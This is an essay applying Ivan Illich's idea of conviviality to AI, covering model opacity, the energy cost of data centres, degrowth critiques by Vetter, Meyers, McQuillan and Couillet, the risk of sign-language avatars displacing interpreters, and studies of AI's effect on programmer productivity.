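People could have complete control of a model that nobody understands. Beinsteiner (2020), in *Conviviality, the Internet, and AI*, thinks this lack of understanding could rule AI out of a convivial society. On his reading, Illich wanted to limit technology chiefly to keep it comprehensible, because people who can't understand or repair their tools fall under the power of experts who can. Beinsteiner also draws on the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who extended Marx's account of the factory worker to knowledge in general. Workers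 lost their craft when machines took over its movements, and Stiegler thought digital devices could similarly take over thinking, and even knowing how to live.

Free software largely avoids this problem, in Beinsteiner's view. Programming remains expert work, but the code is public, and people who can't write it can still argue about what the program should do. Machine learning is harder, because the system derives its own rules from data, whether or not people can understand them. Publishing the code won't help a rejected loan applicant if even the developers can't reconstruct the reason for the rejection. Illich wrote that nobody can "own" a tool that nobody can control, and Beinsteiner suspects that AI is such a tool. He concludes that a convivial society should keep machine learning out of all socially relevant decisions until people can make its findings intelligible, which he allows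 research may one day achieve.

Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, can now identify features inside a model that correspond to recognisable concepts, and can change the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening them. They can't yet fully explain why a large model produced a particular answer, so their work does little to help the loan applicant.

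Beinsteiner also makes comprehensibility more central than Illich did. He writes that environmental protection was not Illich's aim, although biological degradation comes first in Illich's list of imbalances. Few callers in 1973 could have explained how a telephone exchange worked. Illich did complain that pliers and a screwdriver were no longer enough to repair a car, so he cared about comprehensibility, but he did not make it a condition. Opacity is a strong reason to keep a model out of decisions about loans or policing, where the person affected can't check the result, but a much weaker reason not to use one to draft a letter, which the writer can read and correct.

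### The factory behind the home model

Running a model at home changes who controls it, but a company or a state still had to train it on an industrial scale. Quinton and Stefani raise this problem for digital technology in general, asking how anything can be convivial when producing it takes extensive specialised knowledge, enormous investment and industry across the planet.

Illich's text partly answers this question. He never expected people to make all their own tools, and he remarked that some tools depend on a supply of food and others on a supply of ball bearings. He credited the steel axe, the pump, the bicycle and the nylon fishing line with making labour more efficient, and at least the fishing line needs a chemical industry. He wanted criteria for excluding the worst tools rather than an engineering manual for convivial ones, which leaves room for a factory-made tool that serves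 its user well.

The telephone is the best precedent for convivial AI, since the user at home depended on a vast, centrally run network. Quinton and Stefani are puzzled that Illich called the telephone convivial, because the system of the 1970s was closed and its users could not reprogram it. They suggest that a simple service may make up for a closed system. If so, the precedent gives little support for convivial AI. A telephone carries whatever the caller says, whereas a chatbot composes the words, and its makers' choices in training affect them.

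A bicycle also stays useful for decades without further help from the factory. A downloaded model will run as long as the hardware lasts, but it contains no information about events after its training unless someone supplies it, and newer models soon surpass it. A student can use the model they have independently, but to keep up they must wait for one of a small number of organisations to release another.

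The objection is weaker against small models with a single job. A cassava model doesn't have to be kept up to date with the news, and a language community can improve its own speech model at its own pace. The Swiss consortium offers a different answer for general-purpose models. It trained one on public machines and published everything, which gives citizens a better claim to decide what such a model is for. But training still requires a supercomputer, and Illich thought that public ownership could not redeem a tool whose scale was itself destructive. Whether AI training is such a tool depends largely on the energy and materials it consumes.

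## Degrowth writers and the case for limits on computing

Developers want to build a data centre of about 60 buildings in rural Utah. At full capacity it would draw 9 gigawatts, which Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture* puts at twice the state's current power use. Nelder (2026), in *TT#15*, cites an estimate that the data centres planned across the United States could add up to 662 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, or 45 percent of what the country's power industry emits. Vanderbauwhede, in *The growth the AI industry wants is disastrous for climate change*, also counts the emissions from manufacturing the servers. In the worst case, AI data centres would use up the global carbon budget by 2040. These are upper limits, since companies won't build everything they announce and could run some of what they do build on clean power.

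Degrowth writers don't think more efficient AI would be enough, because they consider it very unlikely that rich economies can keep growing and still cut their resource use fast enough. If each query takes less energy, it also becomes cheaper, and people may make so many more queries that total energy use rises. Illich gave them a further reason to limit size itself. In *Energy and Equity* (1974), he compared clean, abundant power to a drug that leaves the body unharmed but enslaves the mind.

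Writers on appropriate technology, which suits local skills, materials and needs, also care about size, because a community can't make or mend a very large system. Hot or Cool's *Convivial Technology* makes this part of its definition, under which a convivial technology needs no heavy infrastructure and very few natural resources. Illich set no such condition, and his favourite example, the telephone, wouldn't meet it.

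Matthias Schmelzer and Steffen Lange argue for less AI in "The case for AI degrowth", published in *Nature Human Behaviour* and shared by DegrowthUK (2026) in October 2026.

### Vetter's matrix

In 2018, after fieldwork with degrowth groups, Andrea Vetter turned Illich's idea of conviviality into a method for assessing technologies. In her Matrix of Convivial Technology, she applies five dimensions to a technology's materials, production, use and infrastructure. Each cell contains pairs of opposites, such as "centralized" and "distributed".

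*Artificial Intelligence in a degrowth context* (Meyers 2024), in the journal GAIA, applies the matrix to predictive maintenance. Sensors monitor a factory's machines, and a machine-learning model predicts when one will fail. Supporters say this prevents leaks, reduces defective products and makes machines last longer.

| Dimension | Vetter's question | What Meyers found |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | What does it bring about between people? | Workers lose control to a system they can't follow, and some chip factories exploit migrant labour |
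| Accessibility | Who can make or use it, where and how? | A handful of companies make the chips, and factories come to rely on outside experts |
| Adaptability | How independent is it, and can people choose whether to link it to other things? | Workers can't easily change or repair it, and it depends on distant servers |
| Bio-interaction | How does it interact with living organisms? | Mining, energy use and electronic waste do harm, and the system only reduces damage elsewhere |
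| Appropriateness | Does the output justify the input in this setting? | Not scored separately: Meyers chose a specific setting for the other four |

Meyers identifies three main obstacles to conviviality: the complexity of machine learning, its environmental impact and the size of its infrastructure. But she doesn't rule out a place for machine learning in degrowth, because Illich accepted some tools that were not convivial. She suggests explainable open-source models, algorithms that use less energy, community-run servers and democratic discussion in the workplace.

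She doesn't score the dimension that would have compared benefits with harms. A factory manager could accept everything in the table and still ask whether the leaks prevented outweigh the damage from making the sensors. The matrix is also stricter than Illich about nature, since Vetter wants a technology to help natural processes as well as do less harm. Meyers admits that most digital devices conflict with some of the matrix's terms, so a poor result is weak evidence against AI in particular.

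Meyers notes that complexity and energy use vary with a model's size, but the matrix also does not include a threshold above which a model is too large.

### McQuillan's decomputing

Dan McQuillan, a former particle physicist who teaches critical AI studies at Goldsmiths in London, goes much further. He wants people to rely less on large-scale computing, a programme he calls decomputing. In *AI Infrastructures, Total Mobilisation and Decomputing* (2025), he identifies scale as the central problem and connects it to the belief that economies must always grow.

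In *AI is a Morbid Symptom of the Interregnum*, McQuillan treats AI as a symptom of real crises, especially the breakdown of the neoliberal order. He argues that AI attracts enormous investment, even though it can't deliver on its claims, because it offers a fake solution to these crises, and that it makes them worse. *Beyond AI*, his preprint of September 2026, adds that AI's demand for energy and resources signals a coming "total mobilisation" of society. It proposes degrowth, deautomatisation and people's councils as the way to develop convivial alternatives based on care.

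In *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover*, McQuillan describes how the American Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting office, set out to review all 76,000 contracts of the Department of Veterans Affairs within 30 days. Its staff told a language model to label diversity contracts "munchable", meaning fit to cancel, and to spare those that directly supported patient care. McQuillan thinks a model can't judge how such services depend on one another. He also blames the state's centralisation and digitisation, which had made it easy to take over in this way. Deautomatisation would return such decisions to people who know the work and those it affects.

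McQuillan's claim that AI doesn't work is the weakest part of his argument. *A Just Transition Means Resisting AI* calls AI's output fake knowledge even when it seems correct, but a program that runs and passes its tests is not fake just because a model wrote it. He doesn't need the claim, because cars took over Los Angeles by working, and a good AI would likewise be harder to refuse than a useless one.

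Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* that "AI" has no coherent referent, so people who protest against it as a single agent unintentionally reinforce the companies' hype and power. McQuillan could reply that he is attacking a system of investments, institutions and ideas as well as the software. But that reply makes it harder to say what someone should do about a cassava model that runs on a farmer's phone without a data centre.

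### People's councils and Illich's courts

McQuillan's councils could help here, since they would examine particular technologies. Union branches, parent-teacher associations or activist groups would form the councils and ask Vetter's questions about any system that an employer or public body wanted to introduce. McQuillan bases the idea partly on Illich's counterfoil research, the search for early signs of harm in a tool. His precedents include workers at Lucas Aerospace in the 1970s, who drew up a plan to switch production from arms to kidney dialysis machines and wind turbines.

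Illich would have found much of this familiar, but he relied on formal legal procedure to make limits binding. McQuillan sees no point in asking existing authorities to enforce their rules against data centres, and prefers direct democratic assemblies.

Assemblies can act without waiting for a sympathetic judge, but they have trouble binding anyone who disagrees. Lucas's management, for example, rejected the workers' plan. A council also has to say whom it speaks for. McQuillan describes councils as a way both to ask difficult questions about AI and to "collectivize the refusal of AI", but these aims could conflict. If a council of blind people decided that they wanted software to describe their surroundings, a commitment to refusing AI would override the people it was supposed to empower.

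A statute would be closer to Illich's remedy. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) proposes a "Limits to AI Act" to curb AI's threats to people and nature. Such a law would bind companies that are outside any council's authority.

McQuillan has no more faith in public ownership than in regulation. *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* (McQuillan, 2026) argues that the liberal push for digital sovereignty, in which countries seek control of their own technology, helps "technofascism". By this reasoning, even the Swiss public model would not address the problem of scale. Illich was less dismissive of public ownership than McQuillan is.

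### From a tablet to a paper chart

Romain Couillet, a researcher at the University of Grenoble Alpes, describes computing less in more practical terms. In *AI faces planetary limits*, he sums up Illich in three conditions: a convivial tool extends its user, remains a means rather than a need, and creates no unequal access. He contrasts the bicycle, which uses 2 kilowatt-hours per 100 passenger-kilometres, with the car, which uses 80. In his view, AI belongs with the car because it takes over people's decisions and know-how and makes them depend on machines and oil.

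Couillet's best example comes from dispensaries in Tanzania that treated very sick children without a qualified doctor. Mortality was high. It fell after staff got a tablet decision aid that used deep learning, but the tablets needed electricity and metals from mines where children worked. The final version was a decision tree on paper, which staff found more intuitive and could use during a power cut. He reports that mortality stayed low, though he gives no figures.

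The clinics gave up the tablets but kept what they had learned from the computing, since the paper decision tree drew on an interpretation of the algorithm. This is a good model for problems whose answer changes slowly and fits on a page, but it would not work for translating a conversation, where every sentence is new.

### When does AI become a radical monopoly?

In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users. This shows that its products are popular, but not that people have lost every other way to meet their needs. Everyone in a town might own a bicycle and still be able to walk to the shops. But a few large employers could create a local radical monopoly by accepting job applications only through an AI interviewer, even if most residents never used AI otherwise.

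To show that a technology has a radical monopoly, a critic would need evidence that the alternatives had disappeared or become too costly. Seron and Fynes (2026), in *Normativity and Productivism*, fear this will happen with AI that translates sign language. Companies already sell signing avatars, which can cost less than interpreters. Once a hospital or school assumes that an avatar is good enough, it has less reason to pay for an interpreter, and hearing people have less reason to learn to sign. Deaf people must then use the avatar or go without translation.

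Deaf people may also have to change how they sign. Meaning in sign language depends on the face, gaze and rhythm as well as the hands. An older British dataset contains informal conversations between people from different regions, but its more popular successor contains only hearing interpreters signing formally for television. Software trained on this formal signing may treat a regional or colloquial sign as a mistake. Seron and Fynes worry that deaf people will censor themselves until they sign, and perhaps think, in ways the software can process.

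They call a radical monopoly "very likely" where AI replaces interpreters and the learning of sign language. The forecast is plausible, but they have no field data and call for research led by deaf people. Such research could measure how many hours of interpreting a hospital books before and after it buys an avatar, how long deaf patients wait when they ask for a human interpreter, and whether sign-language classes close. If interpreting hours hold steady and the avatar covers appointments that previously had no interpreter, the software has added an option.

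Seron and Fynes also describe human interpretation as convivial. Illich might have disputed this, because interpreters are often certified professionals. Hearing people learning sign language fits his idea better, since it lets neighbours talk without a machine or a specialist.

Seron and Fynes accept that AI can support disabled people as long as they still have a choice. The app Be My Eyes connects blind and partially sighted users with sighted volunteers, and now also offers AI. A right to a human interpreter on request would give deaf patients similar protection, if hospitals still employed enough interpreters to honour it.

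### Counting the hours

Even a tool that people are free to refuse could be counterproductive. Illich's clearest attempt to measure counterproductivity was his calculation for the car in *Energy and Equity*. He estimated that the typical American man spent more than 1,600 hours a year on his car, including driving, parking and working to pay for the car, fuel, insurance and taxes. For those hours he travelled 7,500 miles, which works out to about 4.7 miles an hour, not much faster than a brisk walk.

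Illich's calculation is powerful because it includes time that a speedometer doesn't measure, but it can't separate the useful miles from the others. The driver did reach places too far away to walk to, though Illich would answer that cars had pushed homes, shops and jobs apart in the first place, so many of the miles met a need that cars had created.

An equivalent calculation for AI would have to count the time people spend writing prompts, checking answers and correcting mistakes, and the hours they work to pay for subscriptions and any rise in their electricity bills. It should also include the time other people spend dealing with what AI produces. It should measure the benefit in useful results rather than pages of text, since AI can create extra work just as cars created extra miles.

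Suppose an official writes 200 reports a year, and AI cuts the time for each, including checking, from 60 minutes to 40. The official saves about 67 hours. Earning the $240 for a subscription takes 8 hours at $30 an hour, which leaves 59. But if each report now takes a colleague 18 more minutes to read because it is longer or less reliable, the extra reading takes 60 hours, which cancels the gain but would not appear in a study of the official's time alone.

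Most experiments so far have measured only the user's time. The research organisation METR (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 programmers to complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. AI increased their time by 19 percent, but afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

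That result applies to the tools of early 2025. *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) reports a follow-up in which programmers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4 percent less. Chance could explain either figure, but METR thought the results probably understated the benefit. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI.

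The first trial therefore can't support a claim that AI wastes programmers' time today, but it still shows that people can badly misjudge whether a tool saves them time. In the follow-up, some programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, which hints at what Illich feared. But their reluctance doesn't show that they had lost the ability to do so.

None of this locates a second threshold for AI, the point at which it begins to disable its users. Illich could propose a limit of roughly 15 miles an hour for transport because speed is a single quantity that anyone can measure, but AI has no equivalent quantity. A small model that rejects loan applicants without explanation may do more harm than a huge one that helps chemists, so a limit on size would miss some of the worst uses. Energy use is easier to measure, and citizens could cap it, but this would protect the climate without showing where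 the threshold lies.

### Who would pay for the limits?

Illich's critics suspect that limits appeal mainly to people who already have enough. *Enable conviviality and ways to resist enshittification* (2025) calls his attack on modern agriculture a "critique with a full belly" and prefers a combine harvester to days spent bent over in a rice paddy. The same complaint applies to AI. A cap on computing could deprive a patient of a treatment that researchers would have found with more computing power, or a pupil of the only tutor their family could afford.

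Sloane and Moss (2026), in *A Better Burst*, credit AI with faster scientific discovery and major breakthroughs, but they warn of errors spreading through science and of private control over its infrastructure. They want governments to regulate AI as a public utility, as governments once did with railways. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) argues that people should have a protected right of access to AI's outputs because those outputs derive largely from publicly produced knowledge. It extends this right to future generations, so people today may not use up the resources that access depends on.

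McQuillan replies that degrowth would change what an economy produces rather than simply shrink it. He points out that poorer countries already bear many of AI's harms because they supply its minerals and low-paid data labelling. Couillet's clinics suggest that some of the benefits can be kept with far less computing. This is a fair answer where a small model or a paper chart will do, but research that depends on very large models would be set back, and nobody has shown that its benefits are smaller than the harm.

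Degrowth writers have a stronger case against expansion for its own sake than against every large model. A cap on the electricity that data centres may use would force a choice between uses, which a general argument for or against AI does not. But unless the law gave medical laboratories priority, a laboratory could lose power to a company that produces unrequested email summaries if the company could pay more.
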